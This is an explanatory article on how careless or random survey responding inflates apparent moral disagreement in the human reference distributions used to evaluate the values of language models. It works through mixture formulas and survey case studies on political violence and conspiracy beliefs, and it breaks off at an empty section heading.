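# How careless survey answers create false disagreement in human value data used to judge AI models

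## Careless answers and the human standard for AI values

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, answer moral and political questions, and researchers want to know whose values those answers reflect. To find out, they often ask a model and a large group of people the same questions and measure how much the model's answers differ from the people's, which serve as the standard. The human answers come from opinion surveys, psychological questionnaires and annotation projects, in which paid workers label texts or judge which of two AI responses is better.

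Some survey respondents answer without reading the questions. They may want to finish quickly and collect the payment, so they tick boxes more or less at random or choose the same column throughout. In the data, their answers look the same as considered opinions. On a question where nearly everyone agrees, a handful of careless respondents can look like a dissenting minority. A researcher who treats their answers as real opinions will report too much moral disagreement, and may then fault a model for not reproducing it.

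### How answers become a standard

A human reference distribution is the set of shares of people choosing each answer to a question. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) builds these distributions in the usual way, by counting answers. It uses a collection of moral dilemmas in which people had judged an action acceptable or unacceptable, and the shares of the two judgments form the human distribution for each dilemma. The model then answers each dilemma once for every human judgment, and the difference between the human and model "acceptable" shares measures the misalignment. If 70 of 100 people call an action acceptable and the model does so in 95 of 100 runs, the gap is 25 percentage points. Every human judgment counts equally, regardless of how the person arrived at it.

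An older practice in machine learning is to collect several labels for each item, keep the most frequent as the "gold" label and drop the rest. The model in the example has no fault by that standard, since it gives the majority answer. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), which compares how models and people allocate scarce resources, gives a practical reason to look at the whole distribution of answers: models can appear aligned with people in clear cases but diverge sharply from them in contested ones.

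### The case for treating disagreement as information

*The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* (Plank, 2022) argues that much of what dataset builders discard as noise is plausible differences between annotators. The assumption of a single right answer suits "What is the capital of Italy?" much better than "Is this comment toxic?", where people differ because the case is hard, the matter is subjective or more than one answer is plausible. Plank called these differences "human label variation", preferring "variation" to "disagreement" because "disagreement" implies that the competing views cannot all hold. Earlier work that she cites found plausible variation in at least 20 percent of its data. She recommended that dataset builders release every annotator's labels, not only the winning one.

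Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, extended this idea to AI systems as a whole. Pluralistic alignment is the aim that these systems reflect the range of human values and not only the average or majority view. They proposed three ways a model could do this: present the full spectrum of reasonable answers to a question, faithfully adopt a particular perspective on request, or give each answer about as often as a chosen population does. The third, which they call distributional pluralism, makes survey results the standard for judging a model. They objected that training a model towards the average human preference treats human variation as noise when it is signal, and they recommended that researchers compare the distribution of a model's answers with that of a group of people.

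Sorensen and colleagues acknowledged that a model that matches a population will also reproduce its harmful opinions, in proportion, and that somebody has to decide which population it should match. Another difficulty is that the definition takes the population's answers as given. If accidental ticks on one option make up 3 percent of all the answers to a question, a model that matches the data perfectly will give that answer 3 percent of the time because of them.

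Plank's argument does not cover such accidents. Her definition of human label variation assumes that people usually give their best judgment, and it excludes slips of attention, which she classed as errors. She noted that the work of telling errors from signal was "largely overlooked". *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), which defends human variation as worth preserving, also counts sloppiness, misunderstood instructions and technical faults as errors, but not genuine ambiguity and subjectivity. It cites an analysis of two public collections of human preferences between AI responses. People disagreed on more than 30 percent of the examples, and pure annotation error accounted for fewer than a quarter of those cases.

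That figure supports the pluralists, but it is an average across contested examples, where honest disagreement is common. On a question with very little honest disagreement, the same error rate could account for most of the dissent.

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, combine the two ideas in one statistical model. In its basic form, the label a person gives is the true label plus deviations due to the difficulty of the item, the person's stable tendencies, and passing circumstances such as fatigue or distraction. An extended version lets the true label itself differ from person to person, as it must for questions of value, but passing circumstances still affect the answers. When Chew and colleagues fitted the model to a dataset in which several annotators had judged whether one sentence follows from another, they found evidence for every component.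 One can therefore accept Plank and Sorensen's points about the worth of minority views and still hold that some of the recorded disagreement doesn't reflect anyone's views.

### Four ways to arrive at the same tick

Suppose a survey asks people to rate the statement "It is wrong to hurt an animal for fun" on a five-point scale from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree". Nearly everyone strongly agrees, but one man ticks "strongly disagree".

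The respondent may mean his answer. Some people believe that animals have no moral standing and that their pain is never a reason to refrain from doing something. This view is rare, but a reference distribution that left it out would misdescribe the population.

Or he may have read the statement differently. Others pictured a child tormenting a cat, while he thought of fishing, which he considers harmless. If asked about the cat, he would agree with the majority. Such differences are common even in carefully written material. In *Impact of uncertainty and ambiguous outcome phrasing on moral decision-making*, Shou, Olney and colleagues (2020) gave 272 people a series of dilemmas about killing one person to save five. Half read that the deaths and rescues "will" happen, and the other half read that there was a "100% chance" of them. The researchers had excluded everyone who failed a validation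 question. Support for the killing was still higher with the numerical wording, rising in one dilemma from 53 to 67 percent, so many attentive readers had evidently not taken "will" to mean certainty.

Even statements that look beyond dispute can be read in different ways. Sousa, Allard and colleagues (2021), in *Folk Moral Objectivism*, examined a scenario in which a man tests a new knife by stabbing a random passer-by. They noted that the wording does not rule out that the victim had consented, perhaps as part of a ritual, or was guilty of a crime. They were considering how participants imagined someone from a remote culture would understand the scenario, so this shows that such readings are possible but not how many people actually made them. *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts* reports that even for a single common noun, most people an average speaker meets have a measurably different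 concept from the speaker's, and that speakers are relatively unaware of this.

A third possibility is that the man has no settled opinion. He fishes, he has doubts about it, and he would have ticked "agree" last week. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) asked 288 participants to rate six dilemmas about sacrificing one person for five on a seven-point scale, then to rate them again six to eight days later. Of the ratings, 49 percent changed and 14 percent crossed from one side of the scale to the other. They too had removed participants who failed an attention check, so inattention is unlikely to explain most of the changes, although a single check in each session will miss some careless people. Reversals ranged from 8 percent on one dilemma to 20 percent on another, so instability depends on the question, and a statement with near-universal support may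 well get more stable answers.

Finally, he may not have read the statement at all.

Each of the four men appears in the data as one tick in the last column, but they call for different treatment. A researcher should keep the sincere dissenter's answer, rewrite the question for the angler, ask the waverer again, and exclude the man who did not read. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) reviewed 132 publications and interviewed ten researchers for *Data Annotation as Measurement*, and they also concluded that annotation problems that look alike in the results need different corrections. Their list of sources of disagreement differs slightly, because it separates unclear instructions from items that contain too little information and adds the wrong kind of annotator, such as an AI system answering in place of a person. A manager who treats every low-agreement answer as an error and refuses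 to pay for it does not fix an ambiguous instruction.

Asking the same person twice would help distinguish some of these cases, since a sincere dissenter should give the same answer again and a careless respondent often will not. Researchers seldom do this. Harvey and colleagues cite a count of more than 80,000 papers in the main archive of language-processing research, of which 56 reported such a check. A second answer would not settle every case, however. The angler will probably think of angling again, and Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's participants changed their answers while apparently paying attention.

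### What counts as careless

Careless responding is answering without reading or thinking about the question, whatever pattern the answers take. *Detecting Careless Responding in Survey Data Using Stochastic Gradient Boosting* (Schroeders, Schmidt and Gnambs, 2021) includes both deliberate and unintentional lapses in the definition, but excludes faking. Someone who exaggerates symptoms to obtain early retirement gives false answers, but has to read the questions to do so. By the same reasoning, a respondent who reads a statement and picks the most shocking answer as a joke is not careless, though the answer is no more useful to the researcher than a careless one.

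The two main forms of carelessness are random responding, where people pick options more or less by chance, and straight-lining, where they give the same answer to a long run of questions regardless of content. *Careless Response Processes are Heterogeneous* (Denison and Wiernik, 2022) describes random answers as too inconsistent and straight-lined answers as too consistent, and it counts repeating patterns such as 1, 2, 1, 2 as too consistent as well. The paper replies to an experiment that told participants, on alternating pages, to choose any option whether or not it applied to them. The experimenters concluded that measures designed to catch straight-lining do not work. Denison and Wiernik objected that the instructions had produced hardly any straight-lining for those measures to detect.

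Careful respondents can also give identical answers. Skogen, Andersen and colleagues (2025), in *Straightlining prevalence across domains of social media use*, distinguish valid from invalid straight-lining because a person with a consistent view should answer questions on one subject similarly. Someone who detests cruelty will honestly give the same answer to ten statements condemning it. Skogen and colleagues therefore looked for unusually long runs in their survey of Norwegian pupils, flagging a pupil only for at least 16 identical answers in a row within a stretch of 64 statements on varied aspects of social media use.

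Denison and Wiernik observe that researchers generally call the other form "random" in the colloquial sense, not the statistical one. Schroeders and colleagues consider the word a misleading name for careless responding in general, partly because careless answers can follow a pattern and partly because people cannot produce truly random sequences. There is good evidence that people cannot do this. In *An improved modeling approach to investigate biases in human random number generation*, Angelike and Musch (2025) analysed data from 830 people who each tried to produce 200 random digits from 1 to 9. People avoid repeating a digit, and they return too soon to digits they have not used for a while. A model based on such habits predicted the next digit 26 percent of the time, compared with 11 percent by chance. Unlike bored survey respondents, these participants were trying to be random, so their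 habits are at best a rough guide to how bored respondents answer.

For a single question, though, where the whole group's careless answers fall matters more than the order in which one person picks options. People who work through the options too evenly would together spread their answers almost uniformly across the scale, while straight-liners concentrate theirs in whichever column they favour.

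### Notation and a worked question

A few symbols make this easier to handle. A question has K answer options. The attentive distribution, p, gives the shares that a researcher would see if only careful answers counted. The distribution of the careless answers is c. The uniform distribution, u, gives every option the same share, 1/K, and is the special case of c in which careless people spread themselves evenly. The careless share, ε, is the fraction of the answers to a question that people gave carelessly. It belongs to a question and not to a person, since attention can come and go in the course of a survey. The observed distribution is then a mixture:

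observed = (1 − ε)p + εc

*More than just noise* (Ertuna, Kaya-Uyanik and Gençaslan, 2026) reports that published estimates of careless responding range from 3 to 46 percent, varying by sample and detection method.

The statement about hurting animals is the worked example. It has K = 5 options, and its hypothetical attentive answers split 90, 6, 2, 1 and 1 percent from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree". A question like this, on which nearly all attentive people give the same or adjacent answers, is a consensus item. Even here, the attentive distribution is not a record of pure opinion, because it includes the angler and the waverer. The formula separates out only the people who did not read the question. If their answers make up a tenth of the total and are spread evenly across the options, the share for "strongly disagree" is 0.9 × 1 percent plus 0.1 × 20 percent, or 2.9 percent,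 compared with 1 percent among attentive answers alone.

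## How careless answers change the results of a single question

Careless answers change the share of every option, not only "strongly disagree", which rose from 1 to 2.9 percent. Suppose a share ε of answers are careless and spread evenly across the K options, and a share a of attentive people choose a given option. The observed share of that option is (1 − ε)a + ε/K, which differs from a by ε(1/K − a). Careless answers therefore move each option's share toward 1/K. When a tenth of the answers to the worked question are careless, each option's observed share is nine-tenths of its attentive share plus 2 percentage points. "Strongly agree" falls from 90 to 83 percent, while "disagree" and "strongly disagree" together rise from 2 to 5.8 percent.

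Careless people supply 4 of those 5.8 points, so more than two-thirds of the apparent dissenters did not read the statement. Bowling, Huang and DeSimone (2025), in *Insufficient Effort Responding to Psychological Assessments*, estimate that 5 to 15 percent of survey responses may show notable carelessness. If 5 percent of responses were careless, 3.9 percent of all answers would fall at the far end of the worked question, and half of those would be careless. If 15 percent were careless, the far end would hold 7.7 percent of answers, and more than three-quarters of those would be careless.

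The proportional error is largest for the rarest answers. In the worked question, "strongly disagree" nearly triples, while "agree" grows by less than a quarter. The same pattern appears in *Did people really drink bleach to prevent COVID-19?*, a survey of cleaning habits during the pandemic. Problematic respondents were two to three times as likely as others to say they had used cleaning products on bare skin, but eight to twenty-nine times as likely to say they had gargled or drunk diluted bleach. They were less likely than others to report harmless cleaning, which most people did. Random ticking explains both the higher and the lower rates, though the study also found that some problematic respondents tended to say yes to everything.

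On a yes/no question, 1/K is a half, so random answers pull every result towards 50 percent. *More than random responding* describes this problem in the crosswise model, a technique in which respondents reveal only whether their answers to a sensitive question and a harmless one are the same. For a trait that almost nobody has, any random answering produces false positives. The same error can affect the moral dilemmas described earlier, where the two possible judgments are "acceptable" and "unacceptable". If a tenth of the judgments were random, an action that 98 percent of attentive people accept would appear to have about 93 percent acceptance.

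Careless answers that are spread evenly across the options do not change which option is most popular, because they shrink every option's share in the same proportion and then add the same amount to each. A dataset builder who keeps only the majority label is therefore fairly safe from them if each item has enough labels, but a researcher who keeps the whole distribution, as Plank and Sorensen advise, also keeps the false disagreement.

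### The mean and the variance

Score the options from 1 for "strongly agree" to 5 for "strongly disagree", and write μ and σ² for the mean and variance of the attentive answers and μc and σc² for those of the careless ones. The observed mean is

(1 − ε)μ + εμc

so it moves from the attentive mean towards the careless mean by ε times the distance between them. In the worked question the attentive mean is 1.17 and evenly spread answers average 3. With a tenth of the answers careless, the observed mean is 1.35.

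The online appendix to *Addressing Measurement Errors in Ranking Questions for the Social Sciences* derives the same result for an item's average rank. The bias equals the proportion of random answers multiplied by the difference in average rank between random and non-random answers. According to the appendix, researchers cannot tell the size or direction of the bias because they usually know neither the true average nor the distribution of the random answers.

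The direction of the error is easier to guess when opinion is one-sided. Random answers centre on the midpoint of a scale, as Kam (2019) notes in *Careless Responding Threatens Factorial Analytic Results and Construct Validity of Personality Measure*, while attentive answers to a one-sided question average well above or below it. Bowling and colleagues give the example of a seven-point measure of job satisfaction. Most people like their jobs, so attentive workers score well above 4, careless ones score near 4, and the survey makes the workforce look less satisfied than it is. On questionnaires about psychiatric symptoms, random answers raise the average, because most people have few symptoms. *New principles and new paths needed for online research in mental health* uses this case to criticise the habit of treating bad data as noise that a larger sample will average out. A larger sample makes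 the estimate more precise but does not remove the bias.

The variance takes one more step. It equals the mean of the squared scores minus the square of the mean score. The squared scores average (1 − ε)(σ² + μ²) + ε(σc² + μc²), and subtracting the square of the observed mean leaves

observed variance = (1 − ε)σ² + εσc² + ε(1 − ε)(μ − μc)²

The first two terms together give the average spread within the groups. The last term comes from the distance between the groups, and would remain even if all the attentive people gave one answer and all the careless people gave another. In the worked question, the three terms are 0.325, 0.200 and 0.301, which add up to a variance of 0.83, compared with 0.36 without the careless answers.

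Careless answers inflate the variance of one-sided questions most because of that last term. If a question had the same attentive variance of 0.36 but opinion centred on the middle option, the distance between the groups would be zero, and the same careless people would raise the variance only to 0.52. On the worked question they add nearly three times as much. King, Kim and McCabe (2018), in *Random responses inflate statistical estimates in heavily skewed addictions data*, found that as little as 2.5 percent random answering can also inflate correlations between questions when the data are heavily skewed.

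### A question on which people are already divided

Careless answers can also reduce the variance. For example, attentive people might split 45, 5, 0, 5 and 45 percent across the answers to a five-point question. Their mean is 3, the same as that of evenly spread careless answers, so the last term is zero. The attentive variance is 3.70 and the careless variance is 2, so if a tenth of the answers are careless, the observed variance falls to 3.53.

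Under this formula, careless answers lower the variance if σ² is greater than σc² + (1 − ε)(μ − μc)². If the careless answers are spread evenly over a five-point scale, the attentive variance must exceed 2, which requires large groups of attentive answers at or near both ends. These groups must also be balanced enough that, when a tenth of the answers are careless, the attentive mean lies within about one point of the middle. A consensus item cannot meet these conditions because its attentive answers cluster around one value.

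A researcher who uses variance to measure disagreement would therefore overstate the division on the consensus item and understate it on the polarised one. The polarised item has about ten times the variance of the consensus item among attentive people, but only about four times as much in the observed data.

Variance behaves this way because it depends on how far apart the answers are. Random answers to the polarised question put some people between the two camps, closer to each camp than the camps are to each other. Two other common measures of disagreement depend only on the share of answers each option receives, not on the distance between the options.

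Entropy measures how hard it is to predict a respondent's answer. It is the sum of −q log₂ q over all the options, where q is the share of respondents who chose that option. On a five-point question, entropy ranges from 0 bits, when everyone gives the same answer, to 2.32 bits, when all the options are equally popular. Pairwise agreement is the chance that two people drawn at random give the same answer, which is the sum of the squared shares.

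Uniform noise never lowers entropy. When two groups are mixed, the entropy of the mixture is at least the weighted average of the groups' entropies, because knowing a person's group cannot, on average, make their answer harder to predict. The observed entropy is therefore at least (1 − ε) times the entropy of p plus ε times the entropy of u. This average is at least the entropy of p, because no distribution over K options has a higher entropy than u.

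Nor does uniform noise ever raise pairwise agreement. Mixing p with u multiplies every option's distance from 1/K by (1 − ε). The sum of the squared shares equals 1/K plus the sum of those squared distances, so

observed agreement − 1/K = (1 − ε)²(attentive agreement − 1/K)

The right-hand side cannot be negative, and it shrinks as ε grows. Agreement stays the same only if attentive people were already spread evenly.

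In the worked question, entropy rises from 0.63 to 0.98 bits, and pairwise agreement falls from 0.81 to 0.70. Agreement falls this far because a pair is affected if either person is careless. If a tenth of the people are careless, 19 percent of pairs contain at least one of them, and those pairs agree only a fifth of the time. On the polarised question, entropy rises from 1.47 to 1.67 bits and agreement falls from 0.41 to 0.37, even though the variance falls. Whether careless answers appear to raise or lower disagreement can therefore depend on the measure.

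### Straight-lining

Both proofs assume that careless answers are spread evenly. Straight-liners may well favour one column, and then the results can be quite different.

If equal numbers of straight-liners favour each column, they affect a single question exactly as random responding does. Across questions the two habits differ, and Kam notes that they can push correlations in opposite directions. If all the straight-liners favour the same column, the result depends on which column it is. The table shows the worked question when a tenth of the answers are careless.

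| Where the careless answers fall | Variance | "Strongly agree" | Far end (options 4 and 5) | Pairwise agreement | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No careless answers | 0.36 | 90% | 2.0% | 0.81 | 0.63 |
| Evenly across all options | 0.83 | 83% | 5.8% | 0.70 | 0.98 |
| All on "strongly agree" | 0.33 | 91% | 1.8% | 0.83 | 0.58 |
| All on the middle option | 0.63 | 81% | 1.8% | 0.67 | 0.96 |
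| All on "strongly disagree" | 1.65 | 81% | 11.8% | 0.67 | 0.99 |

Midpoint straight-lining raises the variance to 0.63 and lowers pairwise agreement even more than random responding does. But it slightly reduces the share of people who reject the statement, because careless respondents make up a tenth of the sample and none of them disagree. Someone who checks only that share would therefore miss the problem. The population looks less united than it is, and 11.8 percent appear undecided about cruelty to animals.

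Straight-liners who choose the first column make the consensus look stronger by lowering entropy and raising agreement, which uniform noise cannot do. If the same number of people chose the last column instead, nearly 12 percent of respondents would appear to favour cruelty.

### Reverse-worded statements

Questionnaires often include reverse-worded statements, which someone who holds the view being measured should disagree with. The reverse-worded version of the worked question would be "It is fine to hurt an animal for fun". Attentive people who answer consistently would split 1, 1, 2, 6 and 90 percent across the five answers from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree".

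Reversing the statement does not change the effect of careless answers that are spread evenly, because they add equally to both ends of the scale. It matters a great deal if careless people tend to agree. If they split equally between "agree" and "strongly agree", they join the majority on the original statement, and only 1.8 percent of the sample appears to dissent. On the reversed statement, they join the few people who sincerely approve of cruelty, and 11.8 percent of the sample appears to approve.

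In a survey of 1,112 Turkish university students about sustainable development, Ertuna and colleagues found signs that careless respondents lean towards agreement. One item told the students to choose "neutral". Of the 126 who did not, 96.8 percent chose "agree" or "strongly agree". That figure probably overstates the tendency, since anyone who ticked the middle column throughout would have passed the check.

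Removing the 126 careless students changed the means of the six reverse-worded statements by 0.08 to 0.15 points. The average change was 0.034 points across all 36 statements and only about 0.02 across the other thirty. Because the careless students made up 11.3 percent of the sample, a shift of 0.15 implies that their mean on that statement differed from the other students' mean by about 1.3 points on a five-point scale.

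These shifts changed the students' total scores too little to distinguish from chance. Researchers reverse the scoring of reverse-worded statements before adding up the answers, so a habit of agreeing raises the score on one kind of statement and lowers it on the other. But the total still moves towards the midpoint on a one-sided topic, because someone who agrees with both animal statements gets an average score in the middle of the scale, as a random respondent does on average. Reverse scoring also doesn't protect a human reference distribution, because researchers build it from the answers to one question at a time.

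### Scales on which most answers count as support

Many reports reduce a scale to a single figure, the percentage of people who support something. Suppose a fraction ε of the answers are careless and spread evenly over K options, m of which count as support. The reported support is then (1 − ε) times the true level among attentive people, plus εm/K. For example, if 2 percent of attentive people support something and a tenth of the answers are careless, the reported support is 5.8 percent when two of five options count, as on an ordinary agree/disagree scale, and 9.8 percent when four of the five count.

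Westwood, Grimmer and colleagues (2021) criticised a scale of this kind in *Current Research Overstates American Support for Political Violence*. The scale ran from "not at all" to "a great deal", and every answer but the first counted as support for violence. If nobody supported violence and 31 percent of respondents answered at random, the survey would report support of 24.8 percent. The bias would disappear if 80 percent of the disengaged respondents supported violence, and the survey would understate support if more did. This bias is measured against what disengaged people truly think, which the attentive distribution p does not record.

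On such a scale, the middle of the five options counts as a form of support, so straight-liners who always pick it would raise support from 2 to 11.8 percent. In the worked question, midpoint straight-liners slightly reduced the share of answers at the far end.

The same design caused a dispute over belief in conspiracy theories about the coronavirus. A survey in England offered one way to disagree with each theory, "do not agree", and four ways to agree, from "agree a little" to "agree completely". Garry, Ford and Johns (2020), in *Coronavirus conspiracy beliefs, mistrust, and compliance*, randomly assigned 2,057 adults in England to this scale, to its mirror image with four ways to disagree and one to agree, or to a balanced scale with a "don't know" option. On the original scale, 23 percent agreed with the claim that Muslims were spreading the virus as an attack on Western values, compared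 with 13 percent on the balanced scale. Across six conspiracy statements, agreement on the mirror-image scale averaged a quarter of that on the original.

A quarter is the ratio that pure guessing would produce, since one option in five counts as agreement on the mirror-image scale and four in five on the original. This does not prove that people were guessing, because someone who read the statement and had only slight suspicions could choose "agree a little" on one scale and "disagree a little" on the other. Garry and colleagues suggested another explanation, that people who are unsure and have no "don't know" option tend to choose the middle, which counts as agreement on the original scale.

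A smaller experiment better shows how much guessing could explain. Sutton and Douglas (2020), in *Agreeing to disagree*, gave 748 British participants three of the conspiracy statements with different scales. On the scale with four ways to agree, 32 percent endorsed the claim that China had developed the virus as a weapon, compared with roughly 10 percent on conventional scales. Only 2 or 3 percent endorsed the claims about Jews and Muslims on the same lopsided scale. Evenly spread careless answers would have raised agreement with each statement to at least 0.8ε, where ε is the careless share, so that share was below 4 percent for the claims about Jews and Muslims. If it was similar for the claim about China, switching to a balanced five-point scale would have removed at most 1.5 points of noise, but agreement fell by about 22 points. Most of that difference must then have come from people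 who had read the statement, or from careless people whose answers were not spread evenly across the scale.

Freeman, Waite and colleagues (2020), who had run the original survey, defended their scale in *Do letters about conspiracy belief studies greatly exaggerate?* They had wanted to detect any degree of belief, since even slight belief might affect whether people followed social distancing rules. They pointed out that anyone who wanted to finish the survey with little effort could tick "do not agree", and that a different pattern of answers on a different scale does not show which scale is better. They also argued that agreement and disagreement are not opposite ends of one line, because a person may agree a little and disagree a little at the same time.

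This is a reasonable defence of the scale as a way to detect slight belief among people who read the question, but it does not deal with people who did not read it. Unless careless people mostly tick "do not agree", a scale with four ways to agree will count most of them as believers. Removing their answers would correct that part of the error, but the attentive people who ticked "agree a little" would remain. Whether they count as supporters depends on what the researcher means by support.

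## False dissent in surveys on violence, the Holocaust and abortion

Several groups of researchers have measured how much of the apparent support for an extreme view comes from careless respondents. Some compared the answers of attentive and inattentive people, while others put a poll's questions to a more carefully recruited sample. They usually found much less support for the extreme view, but carelessness was seldom the only reason for the difference.

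### Four experiments on political violence

Surveys had suggested that between 8 and 40 percent of Americans supported political violence. One widely used question asked how far people felt it was justified for their own party to use violence in advancing its political goals "these days". Four of the five answers counted as support, a lopsided scale that Westwood and colleagues criticised. In their illustration, 31 percent of respondents answer at random, which produces 24.8 percent support even if nobody really supports violence. The 31 percent was the share of people who failed an attention test in the first of their four experiments, which together had 4,904 participants.

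That experiment began two days after the riot at the US Capitol in January 2021. Participants read a news story about a driver who had driven into a group of people, either Republicans registering voters in Florida or Democratic protesters in Oregon. Some read a version without the politics. The second and third experiments used an invented story about a murder in Iowa. Participants then had to name the state where the event happened, which the story gave in its headline and up to twice more in the text. Westwood and colleagues called people who could do this "engaged" and the others "disengaged". In the second and third experiments, 19 percent failed. In the first two experiments, the researchers had already removed the least attentive people before this test, by excluding anyone who failed an earlier attention check or finished in less than a third of the usual time.

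When the driver had a political motive, 38 percent of disengaged respondents called him justified, compared with 12 percent of engaged respondents. For the political murder, the figures were 34 and 4 percent in the second experiment and 28 and 6 percent in the third. In each experiment, more than half of the apparent approval came from people who could not name the state.

Not all of the disengaged respondents can have been guessing, because the question offered two answers, "justified" and "unjustified", and guessers would have split about evenly between them. If the guessers did split evenly, and the other disengaged respondents held the same views as the engaged ones, guessers made up about two-thirds of the disengaged in the first two experiments and half in the third.

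The same people did much better on the easier question of whether the suspect should face criminal charges. Among the disengaged, 80 to 87 percent said yes, compared with 93 to 99 percent of the engaged. By the same arithmetic, only 25 to 30 percent of the disengaged were guessing. Westwood and colleagues argued that deciding whether an attack is justified takes more thought than deciding whether to prosecute it. They also acknowledged that readers might have found the story detailed enough to support a criminal charge but not a moral judgment. A habit of saying yes would also bring the disengaged closer to the engaged, since "yes" was the majority answer. Whatever the explanation, the share of careless answers seems to vary from question to question, even among the same people.

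A third question asked whether participants supported the suspect's actions, on a balanced five-point scale. Disengaged participants chose the neutral midpoint most often and scattered their other answers across the scale. In the second experiment, 17 percent of them still said they supported the murderer, compared with 2 percent of engaged participants.

In the fourth experiment, participants chose a sentence for a man convicted of a politically motivated crime. The crimes ranged from protesting without a permit to murder. The two groups now gave similar answers. Fewer than 5 percent of engaged participants chose community service for arson, assault with a deadly weapon or murder. Westwood and colleagues credited the precise description of the crime, but the answer scale must have helped too. It had eleven options, so someone choosing at random would pick community service only 9 percent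 of the time.

People who fail an attention test may differ from others in many ways, so these comparisons do not prove that inattention itself raises approval. Westwood and colleagues tested this more directly in the third experiment of a December 2021 draft. They told a random half of the participants, regardless of their actual speed, that they had finished the last page very quickly and would earn a dollar for careful answers. The message raised the share who passed the test by 5.9 percentage points and lowered the share who called the murder justified by 4 points, with a confidence interval from 8 points to almost zero. Answers about supporting or charging the suspect did not change. This is weak evidence that attention reduces approval. If 5.9 percent of participants had switched from the disengaged group's views to the engaged group's, approval would have fallen by only about 1.3 points,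 so the message either also changed the answers of people whose test results stayed the same or had a smaller effect than the estimate suggests.

The published article reports median support for violence of 18.5 percent in existing estimates and 2.9 percent in its own. The difference reflects two changes in method, because Westwood and colleagues both excluded disengaged respondents and asked about specific acts instead of violence in general.

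### Were the disengaged really careless?

The political scientists Kalmoe and Mason, who had devised the general question, disputed the test in *A holistic view of conditional American support for political violence* (2022). They agreed that researchers should discard truly inattentive people, but called the state an insubstantial detail in a 100-word passage and noted that the experimenters' own appendix had mislabelled the states. More seriously, they argued that aggressive people are more likely both to miss such a detail and to endorse violence. Excluding everyone who fails the test would therefore remove some sincere supporters and make the estimate too low.

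In *Reply to Kalmoe and Mason*, Westwood, Grimmer and colleagues answered that, besides excluding the disengaged respondents, they had calculated how high support in the whole sample could be if those respondents' true views were unknown. For the third experiment, the original article put support between 1.8 and 4.2 percent among engaged participants who read that the murderer belonged to their own party. Allowing for any level of support among the disengaged, from 0 to 100 percent, widened the range for the whole sample to between 0.9 and 25 percent.

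That range is too wide to be very informative, so the researchers also assumed that true support among disengaged respondents was at most 20 percent, roughly the median of earlier estimates. This lowered the upper limit for the whole sample to 6.9 percent, the figure in the article's abstract. The limit varies by question, and under the same assumption it was 10.1 percent for calling the murder "justified".

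The ceiling is an assumption, but the conclusion does not depend on its exact value. Overall support for the murder would reach 18.5 percent only if more than 80 percent of disengaged respondents sincerely supported it, which their other answers make hard to believe. In the second experiment, 34 percent of them called the political murder justified but only 13 percent opposed charging the murderer, so at least a fifth of the group approved of the killing and wanted the killer prosecuted. These views are consistent, and some people hold both about civil disobedience, but the combination is unusual for murder, and guessing seems a likelier explanation for most of these answers.

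Westwood and colleagues also cited an independent replication that used a different attention check and different questions, and disengaged respondents again inflated support. Kalmoe and Mason were probably right that the test flagged some sincere people, but the main result does not depend on the question about Iowa.

Insincere answers also explained little of the reported support for violence. In the third experiment, Westwood and colleagues used a question about shark bites to identify likely trolls, and another established test to find people who give false answers out of party loyalty. The likely trolls made up 2.7 percent of the sample and the loyalists 3.6 percent. Removing both groups lowered average support on the five-point scale only from 1.42 to 1.39.

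### How much was carelessness and how much was wording

Participants in the first three experiments also answered the general question about violence, this time on a balanced scale with a neutral midpoint. Their answers let researchers separate the effects of inattention and vague wording. The table gives the percentage who called violence justified, first in general and then in the politically motivated attack described in the story.

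| Experiment | In general, everyone | In general, engaged only | Specific attack, everyone | Specific attack, engaged only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (car attack) | 32% | 21% | 21% | 12% |
| Second (murder) | 29% | 26% | 10% | 4% |
| Third (murder) | 23% | 19% | 10% | 6% |

In the first experiment, approval falls by 20 points between the first column of figures and the last. Removing disengaged respondents accounts for about half of that fall, whether one does this before or after changing the question. It accounts for between an eighth and a quarter of the fall in the second experiment, and about a quarter in the third. Changing the question therefore mattered more in the second and third experiments, although the article's abstract emphasizes random responding.

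Besides being clearer, the specific question offered two answers where the general one offered five, and it asked about very serious crimes. Somebody who thinks smashing a window can be justified may approve of "violence" and condemn murder without inconsistency. When Kalmoe and Mason had asked supporters of violence what they had in mind, the answers ranged from property crime to physical assault, and some people were not thinking of violence at all. Both sides of the dispute treated these answers as support for their position.

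In *Support for Violence in the U.S.*, Ryan Kennedy (2025) asked 502 Americans whether it is ever justified for citizens to resort to violence to achieve their political goals, a question from a recent YouGov poll. An AI interviewer then asked each person up to five follow-up questions about what they had meant. Seventy-three people (14.5 percent) had said that violence can sometimes be justified, but many of them were thinking of the American Revolution or the French resistance to the Nazis. Only about 15 people, or 3 percent of the sample, had in mind violence in the United States today. Sixty-three of the 73 regarded violence as a last resort, and only three thought that people could use it before trying other means.

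These people read the question correctly. It asked whether violence is *ever* justified, and someone who approves of the American Revolution should say yes. Politicians and journalists later mistook the answers for approval of current attacks. Most of the 73 resemble the angler from the animal question, who read the statement but thought of a different case. Their answers would stay in the data even if careless respondents were removed.

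The interviews also loosely limit how many of the 73 could have been ticking at random. All but seven gave an intelligible account of when violence would be acceptable, though someone who had clicked "yes" without reading could have thought of a reason once the interviewer asked for one. Ryan Kennedy described the results as preliminary. He had used an AI model to classify the interviews, although he also read each one, and he accepted that people may be less candid when questions become specific. He suspected some carelessness too, since "yes" was the answer that endorsed violence and bogus respondents tend to agree with anything. IDEA's *Do Americans Really Support Political Violence?* (2025), a summary from the Ohio State University institute where he works, adds that the conversation itself may have shaped people's opinions.

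Other surveys that name the act also find very low support. Good Authority's *Very few Americans support actual political violence. Many more support intimidation* (2025) reports that support for partisan murder was about 3 percent before the assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025 and 1 percent afterwards. The figures would be higher if many respondents had answered at random. Specific questions can also uncover real dissent. In another study that Good Authority describes, nearly 20 percent of respondents would accept somebody sharing the location of the politician they thought was doing the most harm. Results from general questions vary more. PolitiFact cites three polls from late 2025 in which 79 to 91 percent of Americans opposed political violence, so 9 to 21 percent did not say they opposed it.

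### The 43 percent figure

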